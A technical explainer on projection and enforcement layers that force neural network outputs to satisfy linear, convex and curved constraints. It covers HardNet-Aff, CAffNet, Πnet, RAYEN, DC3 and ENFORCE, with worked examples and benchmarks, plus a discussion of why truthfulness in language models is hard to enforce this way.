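# Projecting neural network outputs onto constraint sets, and why truth is hard to enforce this way

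## What it means to constrain a network's output

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output using many adjustable weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs on examples come close to the desired ones. This usually makes the network accurate on average, but it does not guarantee that any single output obeys a rule. A network that predicts how much of a country's electricity comes from coal, gas and wind can return shares that add up to 120%, and an image classifier can label a photograph "shark" but not "fish".

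Projection is one way to repair such an output. It is a final step that replaces the output with the closest one that obeys the rule. Engineers already use steps of this kind for power grids and robot controllers, where breaking a rule can have serious consequences. Since projection can force a network's numbers to sum to 1, it might also be able to force a network's statements to be true. Whether that works depends on what "true" means and on what a projection needs in order to run.

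### Four kinds of output

The simplest output is a vector, or list of numbers, such as three shares, the settings of a hundred generators, or the joint angles of a robot arm. Rules about vectors are mostly equations and inequalities, though *SLP-ProbHard* (2026) also lists order relations, conservation laws and boundary conditions.

A network can also output a tuple of labels, one for each of several questions about the input. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes a classifier that names a drawn shape's colour (yellow, red or blue), form (square, circle or triangle) and size (big or small). There are 18 possible tuples. If every big or yellow shape must be a circle, ten remain: all six kinds of circle, plus the small squares and triangles in red or blue.

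Most classifiers output a probability distribution, which is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each label, that add up to 1. A program then picks the label with the largest number, so a rule about labels becomes a rule about which number must be largest.

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it gives a probability distribution over the next token, and a program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats the model as a single probability distribution over complete texts. A rule can therefore constrain either the distribution or the finished string. The most common technique for strings, masking, sets to zero, at each step, the probability of every next token that would break the rule.

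### Feasible sets, hard constraints and soft constraints

The feasible set contains every output that satisfies the stated constraints. It has ten members for the coloured shapes and infinitely many for three shares that must sum to 1. The feasible set may depend on the input. For example, a network that schedules power stations has to match the demand given in its input, so each level of demand has its own feasible set. A membership test is a computable procedure that determines whether a given output lies in the feasible set. For the shares, the test checks that none is negative and that they sum to 1.

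*Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) expresses the same idea in logic. Each output of the network has a domain of possible values, and a set of logical formulas restricts which outputs can meaningfully go with an input. In the paper's example, the rules are "every shark is a fish", "every trout is a fish" and "no shark is a trout". Under these rules, a classifier may answer "fish" alone, or "shark" and "fish", but not "shark" alone.

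Soft and hard constraints are two ways to get a network to respect a feasible set. A soft constraint adds a penalty during training, in proportion to how badly the network's outputs break the rule. Penalties are popular because they are easy to write down for almost any rule. But someone has to choose how much weight to give the penalty relative to the rest of the training objective, and the trained network can still break the rule. A hard constraint is a condition that every output satisfies by construction, even for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

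Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, compared soft penalties with hard constraints. In one experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a curve that had to stay out of certain regions. The training data were 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, while the tests covered the range from −2 to 2. Over five runs, the largest violation averaged 3.16 units for a plain network and 3.70 for one with a soft penalty, presumably because the penalty applied only at the training points and most violations occurred elsewhere. With a hard constraint, the violation was zero. The penalty did better when they trained networks to steer a simulated vehicle around obstacles, where it cut the largest accumulated violation from about 158 to 7.

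An enforcement layer is a final layer that makes a constraint hard by mapping any raw output into the feasible set. Ordinary networks already contain such layers. Min and Azizan point out that the sigmoid function keeps a number between fixed bounds, that softmax turns any list of numbers into a probability distribution, and that the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is a projection onto the non-negative numbers.

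A projection is an enforcement layer with a particular rule, namely to pick the closest member of the feasible set under a stated measure of distance. An output that was already valid stays where it is. Written as a formula, with r for the raw output and C for the feasible set, the projected output is

y = the point z in C for which ‖z − r‖² is smallest,

where ‖z − r‖² is the squared straight-line distance, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of z and r.

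Every raw output has exactly one closest valid point if C is convex, has at least one member and includes its own boundary. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A disc is convex, but a ring is not, because a segment across the middle leaves it. If C is not convex, several valid points can tie for closest. For example, the centre of a ring is equally far from every point of the inner edge. There may be no closest point at all if C leaves out part of its boundary. If a number must be strictly less than 1 and the network outputs 2, then 0.99 is valid, but 0.999 is closer, and there is always a valid number closer still. Konathala and colleagues face this problem when they require one label to be strictly the most probable, and they solve it by requiring a tiny fixed margin.

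### Three shares that must sum to 1

Suppose a network predicts shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for coal, gas and wind. The prediction is invalid because the shares add up to 1.2 instead of 1. The feasible set consists of all triples of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, which form a triangle in three-dimensional space. This set is called the probability simplex, and it is convex.

*Projection onto the probability simplex* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang, 2013) gives a short proof that you can find the nearest point by adding the same amount λ to every entry and setting to zero any entry that would otherwise become negative. Here the excess is 0.2 and there are three entries, so λ = −0.2/3, or about −0.0667. The corrected shares are 0.4333, 0.3333 and 0.2333.

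A small share may have to be set to zero. For example, raw shares of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.05 sum to 1.35, which is 0.35 too much. Subtracting a third of the excess from each would make the last share negative, so the projection sets it to 0. The other two sum to 1.3, so each loses 0.15, which gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

Subtraction may look like an odd choice, because most people would divide 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 by their sum. That gives a valid answer too, and so does softmax:

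| Rule | Coal | Gas | Wind | Straight-line distance from the raw output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract equally (projection) | 0.433 | 0.333 | 0.233 | 0.115 |
| Divide by the sum | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.118 |
| Softmax | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.301 | 0.149 |

Dividing by the sum is itself a projection if one measures distance by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another that compares ratios instead of differences. Which valid output is closest therefore depends on the chosen distance.

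All three rows of the table are valid, but they disagree, so at most one of them can be exactly right, and quite possibly none is. If the country in fact gets 20% of its electricity from coal, 20% from gas and 60% from wind, those shares also sum to 1. The membership test can't distinguish them from the shares in the table, because it checks only the sum and uses no data about the country's power stations.

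### Why the correction has to let gradients through

One can add the projection after training the network, but much of the research includes it during training so that the network learns to produce raw outputs that are good after correction. Gradient-based training then usually requires differentiating through the projection.

A loss function expresses as a single number how bad an output is. For each weight in the network there is a slope, which tells how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly; the list of all these slopes is the gradient. The training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again, and repeats this a great many times. It finds the slopes with the chain rule of calculus, multiplying the effects of successive layers from the loss backwards. Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, write out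 what happens when the last layer is a projection. With L for the loss, y for the projected output, r for the raw output and θ for the weights,

dL/dθ = (dL/dy) · (dy/dr) · (dr/dθ).

The middle factor describes how the projection changes the corrected output when the raw output changes. In the shares example, raising the raw coal share by 0.03 raises the corrected coal share by 0.02 and lowers the other two by 0.01 each, so gradient can pass through the projection. Raising all three raw shares by the same amount does not change the corrected shares, so the gradient in that direction is zero. This is harmless because the projection removes any common excess.

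Projecting an output onto the feasible set can stop a network from learning from an example. Suppose the output must be a number between 0 and 1, and the right answer is 0.8. Raw outputs of 3 and 2.9 are both corrected to 1, so a small training step from 3 to 2.9 doesn't change the corrected output. The gradient is zero, and the network learns nothing from this example even though its answer is wrong. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, call this gradient saturation and attribute it to the way a nearest-point projection sends many different outside points to the same point on the boundary. They replace the projection with a layer that sends different raw outputs to different points strictly inside the feasible set, so the corrected output can approach the boundary but never reach it. Konathala and colleagues keep their projection and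 add a penalty on the distance between the raw and corrected outputs, which restores a gradient in the directions where the projection had made it zero.

(A training method with a similar name, projected gradient descent, does something else. As *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* (2026) explains, it applies the projection to the variables under training, whereas a projection layer acts on the outputs.)

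### What any projection needs

A projection needs a formal description of the output, a membership test and a measure of distance. These are easy to supply for the shares. The output is three numbers, the test checks their sum, and the distance is ordinary Euclidean distance. Text is much harder because, although a string of tokens is a formal object, the natural measures of distance between strings do not follow meaning. "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" differ by one character, while two sentences that give the same advice may have no words in common.

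The membership test can be harder still. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a valid set and an error set. They give "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" as an example of a valid text and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" as an example of an error. In principle, the valid set is a feasible set like any other, but defining it doesn't provide a procedure for recognising its members. The two sentences have the same form, and nobody can tell which is valid by inspecting the strings. In their analysis, deciding which set a text belongs to is a classification problem that has to be learned from labelled examples, and a classifier can get it wrong.

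### Three requirements that go by the name of truth

People who ask for truthful output may be asking for any of three different things.

A set of statements is logically consistent if they could all be true together under the stated rules. If the rule is that every shark is a fish, then "This animal is a shark, and it is not a fish" is inconsistent, and one can see this without looking at the animal. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of errors in language models, likewise defines logical inconsistency as contradiction within a response, regardless of whether the response is factually accurate.

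Agreement with a stored record means a statement matches a particular document or database. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news article that reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion for a company, TechCorp, against an expected $2.3 billion. The summary sentence "TechCorp exceeded analyst expectations" fails because it contradicts the article.

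A statement is factually accurate if it matches how the world is. Another of their examples, "Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023", is false because Jon Fosse won that year, although the statement doesn't contradict itself or any document supplied with the question.

Usage in the field is not settled. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) counts contradicting a knowledge base as a failure of logical consistency, and uses "factual consistency" for agreement with single facts in a knowledge base. Agreement with a record is not necessarily agreement with the world, and the distinction is worth keeping because the two requirements can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address, which is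 correct about the world but contradicts the passage.

Statements can also be consistent with each other without being accurate. The philosopher Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that if truth consists in correspondence to facts, coherence cannot be a test of truth, because a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might still not match reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* sets out this argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* gives the example "I am a coffee cup", which coheres well enough with a suitable choice of other propositions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) offers methods for making a language model's answers agree with each other, but acknowledges that these methods do not also ensure agreement with reality.

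A projection can enforce any of these three requirements only if someone can express it as a feasible set. A computer must be able to test whether an output belongs to that set, and there must be a distance measure under which the nearest valid output is useful.

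## Projecting onto linear and convex constraints

Many rules that engineers want a network to obey are linear, meaning that they limit a weighted sum of the outputs. Examples include a budget, the capacity of a power line and a limit on a motor's speed. Linear constraints always produce a convex feasible set, so if any valid output exists, exactly one is nearest to the raw output. The difficulty of computing this nearest output depends mostly on how many constraints apply at once.

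### One linear inequality

For a single inequality, a short formula gives the nearest valid point. Write the constraint as a·y ≤ b, where a is a list of weights, b is the limit and a·y is the weighted sum of the outputs. The outputs that meet the limit exactly form a flat boundary (a line if there are two outputs, a plane if there are three), and the direction a is perpendicular to it. If the raw output r breaks the constraint, the shortest way back runs along that perpendicular, so the corrected output is y = r − t·a for some number t. Substituting this into a·y = b gives a·r − t‖a‖² = b, and therefore t = (a·r − b)/‖a‖². If r already obeys the constraint, t should be zero. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, covers both cases:

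y = r − t·a, with t = ReLU(a·r − b)/‖a‖².

Min and Azizan give an example with two outputs that must satisfy y₁ ≥ x·y₂, where x is the network's input. In the form above, a = (−1, x) and b = 0. If x is 1 and the network returns (3, 5), then a·r = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2, so t = 1 and the corrected output is (4, 4). If x is 2, the constraint changes, and the same raw output becomes (4.4, 2.2). The formula takes only a few multiplications. Researchers in control theory were already using it, for example to learn models of physical systems that are guaranteed to be stable.

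### Several inequalities at once

Applying the formula to each constraint in turn does not work in general, because satisfying one constraint can violate another. Finding the nearest valid point becomes a quadratic program, which here means minimising a squared distance subject to linear constraints. Quadratic programs of this kind have no general solution formula. Min and Azizan's method, HardNet-Aff, instead uses a formula that gives a valid point, but not necessarily the nearest one.

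They stack the constraints as the rows of a matrix A, with a list l of lower limits and a list u of upper limits, so that the requirement is l ≤ Ay ≤ u. All three may depend on the input. An equality is a row whose two limits coincide. The corrected output is

y = r + A⁺[ReLU(l − Ar) − ReLU(Ar − u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

The term in square brackets lists how far each weighted sum is below its lower limit or above its upper limit. Multiplying by A⁺ converts that list into a change in the outputs.

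The method makes two assumptions. For every input, at least one output must satisfy all the constraints. The matrix must also have full row rank, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others, and this is only possible if there are no more rows than outputs. Full row rank makes AA⁺ the identity matrix, so multiplying the formula by A gives

Ay = Ar + ReLU(l − Ar) − ReLU(Ar − u).

A weighted sum that was too low therefore ends up at its lower limit, one that was too high ends up at its upper limit, and the rest do not change, so every constraint holds.

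HardNet-Aff's result can be further from the raw output than necessary. Suppose the constraints are y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, and the raw output is (0.8, 1.0). Since y₁ already satisfies its limit, HardNet-Aff leaves it unchanged and subtracts the whole excess of 0.8 from y₂, which gives (0.8, 0.2). This point is 0.8 away from the raw output. The nearest valid point, (0.4, 0.6), splits the excess equally and is only 0.57 away. Min and Azizan call their rule a parallel projection because it moves the output parallel to the boundary of every constraint that the output already satisfied.

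The rank assumption excludes some ordinary problems. Three electricity shares that must be non-negative and sum to 1 need four rows (one for each share and one for the sum), but there are only three outputs. Suppose a single output must be at most 1 and also at most 2, and its raw value is 3. AAᵀ has no inverse, and the standard substitute, the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, averages the two corrections of 2 and 1, giving an output of 1.5, which exceeds the limit of 1. Deleting the looser limit would fix this example, but when the limits depend on the input, which one is looser can change from input to input.

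*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) drops the rank assumption and allows any number of linear inequalities. If the raw output is invalid, the layer goes through the possible combinations of constraints, each containing at most as many constraints as there are outputs. For each combination, it computes the point nearest to the raw output where those constraints hold with equality. It then discards the points that violate any other constraint and returns the remaining one closest to the raw output.

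The example with two outputs has three combinations. Imposing y₁ = 1 alone gives (1, 1), which breaks the limit on the sum. Imposing y₁ + y₂ = 1 alone gives (0.4, 0.6), and imposing both gives (1, 0). The layer returns (0.4, 0.6) because it is the closer of the two valid candidates. At least one candidate is always valid, because a feasible set with flat sides has a corner or, if it has no corner, an endless edge or face whose points are all valid, and some combination of constraints defines that corner, edge or face.

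The layer can also include a second, trainable network. When a combination of constraints leaves some freedom, as y₁ + y₂ = 1 does, this network can move the candidate along the line. The layer returns the nearest valid point if this adjustment is set to zero, but may not otherwise. Zhao and colleagues warn that the output can jump when two candidates are equally close.

The drawback is the number of combinations, which can reach 2ᵐ − 1 for m constraints. A "lite" version tries only single constraints and combinations of the largest size, but for 40 inequalities on 20 outputs that still leaves about 138 billion combinations. CAffNet in its current form therefore suits only small problems.

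### Finding the nearest point by iteration

The older approach is to solve the quadratic program numerically inside the network. Amos and Kolter's OptNet (2017) made a quadratic program into a network layer. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal et al., 2019), the basis of the cvxpylayers package, did the same for a wider class of convex problems. These layers can solve many problems besides projection, but they are slow. Grontas and colleagues built Πnet for projection alone, so it can exploit the structure of that problem.

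The method describes the feasible set as the overlap of two sets that are each easy to project onto. For linear constraints, it adds one auxiliary variable for each inequality, set equal to that inequality's weighted sum. These new equalities and the original ones define a flat set, and a matrix formula gives the nearest point on it. The inequalities become separate limits on the auxiliary variables. These limits form a box, and projecting onto it only requires clipping each auxiliary variable to its range. The same method works for some curved convex sets, including balls and cones.

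The electricity shares don't even need auxiliary variables. The flat set contains all triples that sum to 1, and the box contains all triples without negative entries. Πnet keeps a working point s, which can start at the raw output r, and repeats three steps (the Douglas–Rachford algorithm):

1. Project s onto the flat set, and call the result z.
2. Go past z by the same distance again, to 2z − s. Take a weighted average of this point and r, clip it to the box, and call the result t.
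3. Add t − z, or a multiple of it, to s.

Because step 2 averages with r, the process moves to the valid point nearest r rather than to an arbitrary valid point. Once z and t are equal, s stops changing, and their common point lies in both sets.

For the raw shares (0.9, 0.4, 0.05), the exact projection is (0.75, 0.25, 0). With equal weights in the average and the plain sum in step 3, z takes these values:

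| Round | Coal | Gas | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7833 | 0.2833 | −0.0667 |
| 2 | 0.7611 | 0.2611 | −0.0222 |
| 3 | 0.7537 | 0.2537 | −0.0074 |
| 5 | 0.7504 | 0.2504 | −0.0008 |

The shares sum to 1 in every round because z always lies on the flat set. But the wind share is also negative in every round. The error shrinks to a third of its previous size each time but never reaches zero.

An iterative layer's constraints are "hard" only up to a small error. Πnet runs a fixed number of rounds and returns the last z, so its equalities hold up to rounding error and its inequalities hold only within a tolerance. Grontas and colleagues accept a solution only if no constraint is off by more than 0.001, and they note that a solver with errors below 0.00001 counts as highly accurate. A wind share of −0.0008 would pass the 0.001 test. That is fine for most purposes, but a program that takes the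 logarithm of the share would fail. One remedy is to set a slightly stricter constraint than needed, such as a wind share of at least 0.001. In theory, HardNet-Aff and CAffNet have no such tolerance, and their only error is the rounding error of computer arithmetic.

Training also requires the derivative of the projected output with respect to r. Πnet computes it using the fact that s no longer changes at the end, which avoids storing every round, as applying the chain rule to each one would require. For example, suppose each round replaces s with s/2 + r. The process settles where s = s/2 + r. Differentiating both sides shows that the slope of s with respect to r equals half of itself plus 1, so it is 2 regardless of the number of rounds. With many variables, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations, which Πnet solves approximately with a second iterative method. The gradient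 is approximate for this reason and because Πnet uses the last s in place of the exact resting point.

### Following a ray to the boundary

Radial mappings avoid both the quadratic program and the rank assumption. They need an anchor, a point strictly inside the feasible set. If the raw output is outside the set, the layer returns the point where the straight line from the anchor to the raw output leaves the set. Tordesillas, How and Hutter's RAYEN (2023) is a layer of this kind.

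For linear inequalities, the stopping point has a formula. With anchor p, the output can move a fraction (b − a·p)/(a·(r − p)) of the way from p to r before it reaches the boundary of a·y ≤ b, provided the line heads towards that boundary. The smallest of these fractions applies, or 1 if they are all larger than 1. With the two limits from before, anchor (0, 0) and raw output (0.8, 1.0), the limit on y₁ gives 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the limit on the sum gives 1/1.8 ≈ 0.556, so the result is about (0.44, 0.56). This is close to the nearest valid point, but another anchor would give a different result. Redundant constraints don't change the result, since the tighter ones supply the smallest fraction. When the feasible set changes with the input, however, the program may have to find a new anchor every time, which can take a lot of computation.

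Schneider and Kuhn's soft version multiplies the distance from the anchor by a further factor, which is always below 1 and grows with d, the distance between the raw output and the anchor. One factor they propose is ε + (1 − ε)d²/(d² + λ), where ε and λ are settings. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, the raw output (0.8, 1.0) goes to about (0.29, 0.37). A raw output twice as far from the anchor in the same direction goes to (0.39, 0.49), whereas RAYEN would send both to the same boundary point.

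The extra factor also moves outputs that were already valid. With the same settings, (0.2, 0.2) goes to (0.03, 0.03). A projection would leave valid outputs unchanged, so the soft mapping is not a projection in that sense, and Schneider and Kuhn intend it for use throughout training, not for correcting a finished network. The mapping also makes answers on the boundary hard to reach, since the raw output has to grow without limit to approach them.

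### What gets lost in the gradient

When the raw output breaks a single inequality, the derivative of the projection is

dy/dr = I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a direction by this matrix removes its component along a and keeps the rest. Training can still slide the output along the boundary, but it gets no signal to move the output off it.

In the example where (3, 5) becomes (4, 4), suppose the right answer is (6, 2), which is valid because 6 ≥ 2. Moving the corrected output in the direction (1, −1) would reduce the loss. But this direction is perpendicular to the boundary, so a small change to the raw output in that direction leaves the corrected output at (4, 4). The gradient is zero, and the network learns nothing from the example. If the right answer were on the boundary, for instance at (5, 5), losing the perpendicular component of the gradient would not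 matter.

For HardNet-Aff, the gradient vanishes whenever the direction that would reduce the loss is a combination of the weights of the violated constraints. If there are as many constraints as outputs and the raw output violates all of them, the gradient vanishes whatever the right answer is. Min and Azizan argue that this is rare in practice, because training averages the gradients of many examples and some of those will be non-zero. They test a network with two layers of ten units each, whose second output may not exceed 0.9. Training on one example got stuck, but adding a second example or making the learning rate ten times as large fixed it. This shows that the problem can go away, but one small network is little evidence of how often it does. They also suggest training without the layer at first, with a penalty for violations, so that the raw outputs are mostly valid when the layer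 is added.

Schneider and Kuhn's experiments suggest that it can matter in realistic tasks. They trained networks to divide money among 11 assets with at most 25% in any one, and scored them by Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. Over five runs, nearest-point projection averaged 0.44, RAYEN 0.60 and the soft mapping 0.70. In a second task, distributing ride-sharing cars over 150 city zones, the network with nearest-point projection met 72% of demand, while those with the other layers, including RAYEN and an adapted HardNet, all met 84%. Lost gradients probably don't explain all of these differences, because RAYEN also sends many raw outputs to one boundary point, yet it did as well as the soft mapping on the ride-sharing task.

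Leaving the layer out of training may not help. Zhao and colleagues tried it with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. When they trained the network without constraints and added the projection afterwards, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal.

### What the approximation theorems promise

By the universal approximation theorem, a large enough ordinary network can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Min and Azizan prove that networks with the HardNet-Aff correction layer can still do this for any continuous function that obeys the constraints. There are similar proofs for CAffNet and the soft radial mapping.

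The argument is simplest for nearest-point projection. Suppose the right answer satisfies the constraints, so that it lies in the feasible set. The raw output, its projection and the right answer then form a triangle. Because the feasible set is convex, all of it lies on or beyond the plane that passes through the projection, perpendicular to the line from the raw output. The angle at the projection is therefore at least 90 degrees, and the side opposite it, from the raw output to the right answer, is the longest. So projecting never moves the output further from the right answer.

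HardNet-Aff has a weaker guarantee, because its correction can increase the error. If the right answer in the earlier example is (0, 1), the raw output (0.8, 1.0) is 0.8 away from it, and HardNet-Aff's correction to (0.8, 0.2) increases the distance to 1.13. Moving to the nearest valid point would have reduced it to 0.57. But Min and Azizan show that the correction can multiply the error by at most 1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector. This bound is about 6.2 in the example. Because the factor is bounded, the corrected output can still be made as accurate as one likes by making the raw output accurate enough.

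These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not how large the network must be or that training will find the weights. In the vanishing-gradient example, a network that returns (6, 2) exists, but gradient descent on that one example will not reach it. The theorems also cover only functions that obey the constraints. If the true function violates them, no choice of weights can make the network match it.

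### Measured violations, accuracy and speed

Min and Azizan use a benchmark by Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021), as do Grontas and colleagues. The network receives the right-hand sides of some linear equalities and has to output the solution of an optimisation problem constrained by those equalities and some fixed inequalities. The feasible set is convex, although the objective is not. Donti, Rolnick and Kolter also proposed a method, DC3, which uses gradient steps to reduce violations of the inequalities.

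Min and Azizan's version has 100 outputs and 100 constraints (50 equalities and 50 inequalities), the most the rank assumption allows. They compared HardNet-Aff with IPOPT, a conventional solver. Times in the table are for the whole test set, and a lower objective is better.

| Method | Objective | Largest equality violation | Test time (ms) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | −14.28 | 0.0 | 1,182 | none |
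| Plain network | −27.43 | 15.1 | 0.32 | 78 |
| Soft penalty | −13.13 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 78 |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0.0 | 9.61 | 3,607 |
| HardNet-Aff | −14.10 | 0.0 | 6.69 | 1,344 |

The plain network had the lowest objective only because it ignored the constraints. HardNet-Aff came within about 1.3% of the solver's objective in less than a hundredth of the time, though it took 17 times as long to train as the plain network.

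Grontas and colleagues ran a small version of the same size and a large one with 1,000 outputs, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities. They also tested JAXopt, a general-purpose optimisation layer that runs on graphics processors. These are median times in seconds, for one problem and for a batch of 1,024:

| Method | Small, one | Small, batch | Large, one | Large, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | 0.033 | 41.7 | 10.2 | 10,720 |
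| JAXopt | 0.013 | 0.14 | 0.058 | 19.4 |
| DC3 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| Πnet | 0.0056 | 0.013 | 0.0063 | 0.28 |

On the vast majority of the test problems, Πnet violated no constraint by more than 0.001 and reached an objective within 5% of the solver's. DC3 was faster, but on the large problems it violated the constraints too much for its answers to be useful. Training with JAXopt on the large problems took about 14 hours. 25 passes through the training data on the small problems took about ten minutes with cvxpylayers and four seconds with Πnet.

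The gap between three hours and 0.28 seconds is partly due to batching, since the solver's batch time is roughly 1,024 times its time for a single problem. Πnet's advantage can also disappear on easy problems. With a convex objective and 100 outputs, the solver OSQP took 0.0006 seconds to solve one problem, while Πnet took 0.0055.

Zhao and colleagues tested CAffNet on much smaller problems, with more constraints than HardNet-Aff's assumptions allow. One was an optimisation problem with five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities. HardNet broke nearly all the equalities, by up to 0.014, and CAffNet broke none. This is consistent with the zero violations Min and Azizan reported for HardNet, because this problem has eight constraints and only five outputs. CAffNet also came closer to the solver's objective value (−0.343, against −0.349 for the solver and −0.318 for HardNet). But it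 took about 1.3 seconds to solve 1,000 test problems, compared with 0.0018 seconds for HardNet. Most of the difference is presumably because writing each equality as two inequalities gives 11 constraints and 1,023 combinations. CAffNet's lite version took 0.71 seconds.

Zhao and colleagues report that CAffNet had a mean squared error of 0.0012 on a curve-fitting task, 73% lower than the 0.0045 of a network trained with a soft penalty. The penalised network's error had a standard deviation of 0.0057 over five runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

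In the vehicle experiments, the networks that obeyed the constraints had higher costs than the networks with a soft penalty. In Min and Azizan's simulation, HardNet-Aff had no violations and an average cost of 519, compared with 480 for the soft penalty, which had violations. A conventional safe controller, which makes the smallest safe change to each command, also had no violations, but its average cost was 948. In Zhao and colleagues' simulation, CAffNet had no violations and about twice the cost of the network with a soft penalty.

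The constraints in these simulations apply to the vehicle's commands. A calculation based on the vehicle's equations of motion converts "stay out of the obstacle" into limits on acceleration or speed, and the layer enforces those limits. Zhao and colleagues caution that the guarantee does not ensure an accurate model of the vehicle or a complete list of constraints. If the wheels slip on ice, the vehicle can hit the obstacle even when every command satisfies the constraints.

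## Curved constraints and constraints with "or"

The layers described so far need linear or at least convex constraints, but many physical laws are neither. Suppose a network predicts the current and voltage of a device that draws 4 watts. Power is current times voltage, so the outputs must satisfy y₁y₂ = 4. The pairs (1, 4) and (4, 1) are both valid, but the point halfway between them, (2.5, 2.5), gives 6.25 watts, so the feasible set is a curve that is not convex.

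Curved constraints rarely have a formula for the nearest valid point. The methods below make repeated small corrections instead, and their guarantees are weaker than those for linear constraints.

### DC3: complete, then correct

*DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) treats equalities and inequalities separately. The network outputs only some of the variables, and the layer computes the others from the equalities. In the example, the network outputs a current z, and the layer computes the voltage as 4/z. If the equations have no explicit solution, the layer solves them with a numerical root-finder such as Newton's method. Training requires the slope of the computed variables with respect to z, which comes from differentiating the constraint itself. In the example, this slope is −y₂/y₁.

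The correction step deals with the inequalities. Suppose the device also needs at least 2 volts. If the network outputs a current of 3, the completed voltage is only 1.33. DC3 lowers the squared violation by gradient descent:

z ← z − γ · (slope of ‖ReLU(g)‖² with respect to z),

where g lists how far each inequality is exceeded and γ is a step size. With γ = 0.5, and with the voltage recomputed after every step, the current falls from 3 to 2.70, then to 2.42, and reaches 2.0025 after five steps. The voltage is then 1.9975, which is still slightly too low. (The paper's formula moves the voltage in a straight line along its slope instead of recomputing it. On a curved equality this drifts off the curve, and the product after the first step is 3.96.)

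The correction provably converges if the constraints are linear. For other constraints, Donti and colleagues rely on the network's output already being close to valid, so they also penalise violations during training. In their test on a simulated power grid with 57 nodes, the largest violations averaged 0.00 to two decimals with the penalty, but 2.60 for the equalities and 2.33 for the inequalities without it.

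With the penalty, DC3 ran about ten times as fast as a conventional solver at almost the same cost. In 3 of the 100 test cases, its cost was up to 5.5% below the solver's optimum, which the paper attributes to slight constraint violations. Violations too small to show in a table of averages can therefore still matter.

### ENFORCE: repeated linear projection

Lastrucci and Schweidtmann (2025), in *ENFORCE*, replace the curve near the current output with its tangent, project onto the tangent using the formula for linear equalities, and repeat from the new point. The update is

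y ← y − Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹c(y),

where c(y) lists how far each equality is off and B is the matrix of slopes of the constraints with respect to the outputs.

For a raw output of 3 amps and 2 volts, the power is 2 watts too high and B = (2, 3). The first step gives (2.692, 1.538), whose product is 4.142. The second step brings the product to 4.0009, and the third brings the error below a ten-millionth. The result, (2.669, 1.498), is valid to within rounding but is not quite the nearest valid point, which is (2.714, 1.474).

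The guarantee is local. If the constraints are smooth near some valid point, their slopes there are linearly independent, and the raw output starts close enough to that point, the violation eventually falls below any chosen tolerance. From further away, the tangent can be a poor approximation. At (0.1, 0), for example, the slopes are (0, 0.1), so a single step changes only the voltage and leads to (0.1, 40). This satisfies the constraint exactly, but it is 40 units from the starting point, when a valid point lies within 2.8.

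ENFORCE handles an inequality g ≤ 0 by turning it into an equality with an extra variable λ. It requires

√(λ² + g²) − λ + g = 0,

which holds only if λ ≥ 0, g ≤ 0 and at least one of them is zero. (The program adds a tiny constant under the root to avoid a kink.) The same update then applies to the outputs and the extra variables together.

In the largest test of curved constraints, the network had 200 outputs and 150 quadratic equalities. The largest violation averaged 497 for a plain network, 79 for one with a soft penalty and 0.00 for ENFORCE. ENFORCE took 0.14 seconds against 3.4 for a conventional solver, and its objective was within 6% of the solver's. In a smaller problem about blending fuel streams, which also had inequalities, ENFORCE's violations were below 0.0000001. These results suggest that trained networks often start close enough. But the computation for each step grows with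 the cube of the number of equalities, so thousands of them would make it slow.

Projection onto a curve can also move an output further from the right answer, which projection onto a convex set never does if the right answer is in that set. If the outputs must lie on a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, the nearest valid point to the raw output (0.1, 0) is (1, 0). When the right answer is (−1, 0), this projection increases the error from 1.1 to 2. For this reason, Lastrucci and Schweidtmann apply the projection during training only when it improves the loss.

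### HardNet++: smaller, damped steps

In *HardNet++* (2026), Goertzen and Alim, together with Min and Azizan, extend HardNet to curved equalities and inequalities. Their update is

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹r(y),

where J contains the slopes of all the constraints, r(y) lists the violations (zero for a satisfied constraint) and ε is a positive setting. Without ε, this would be the HardNet formula applied to the tangents.

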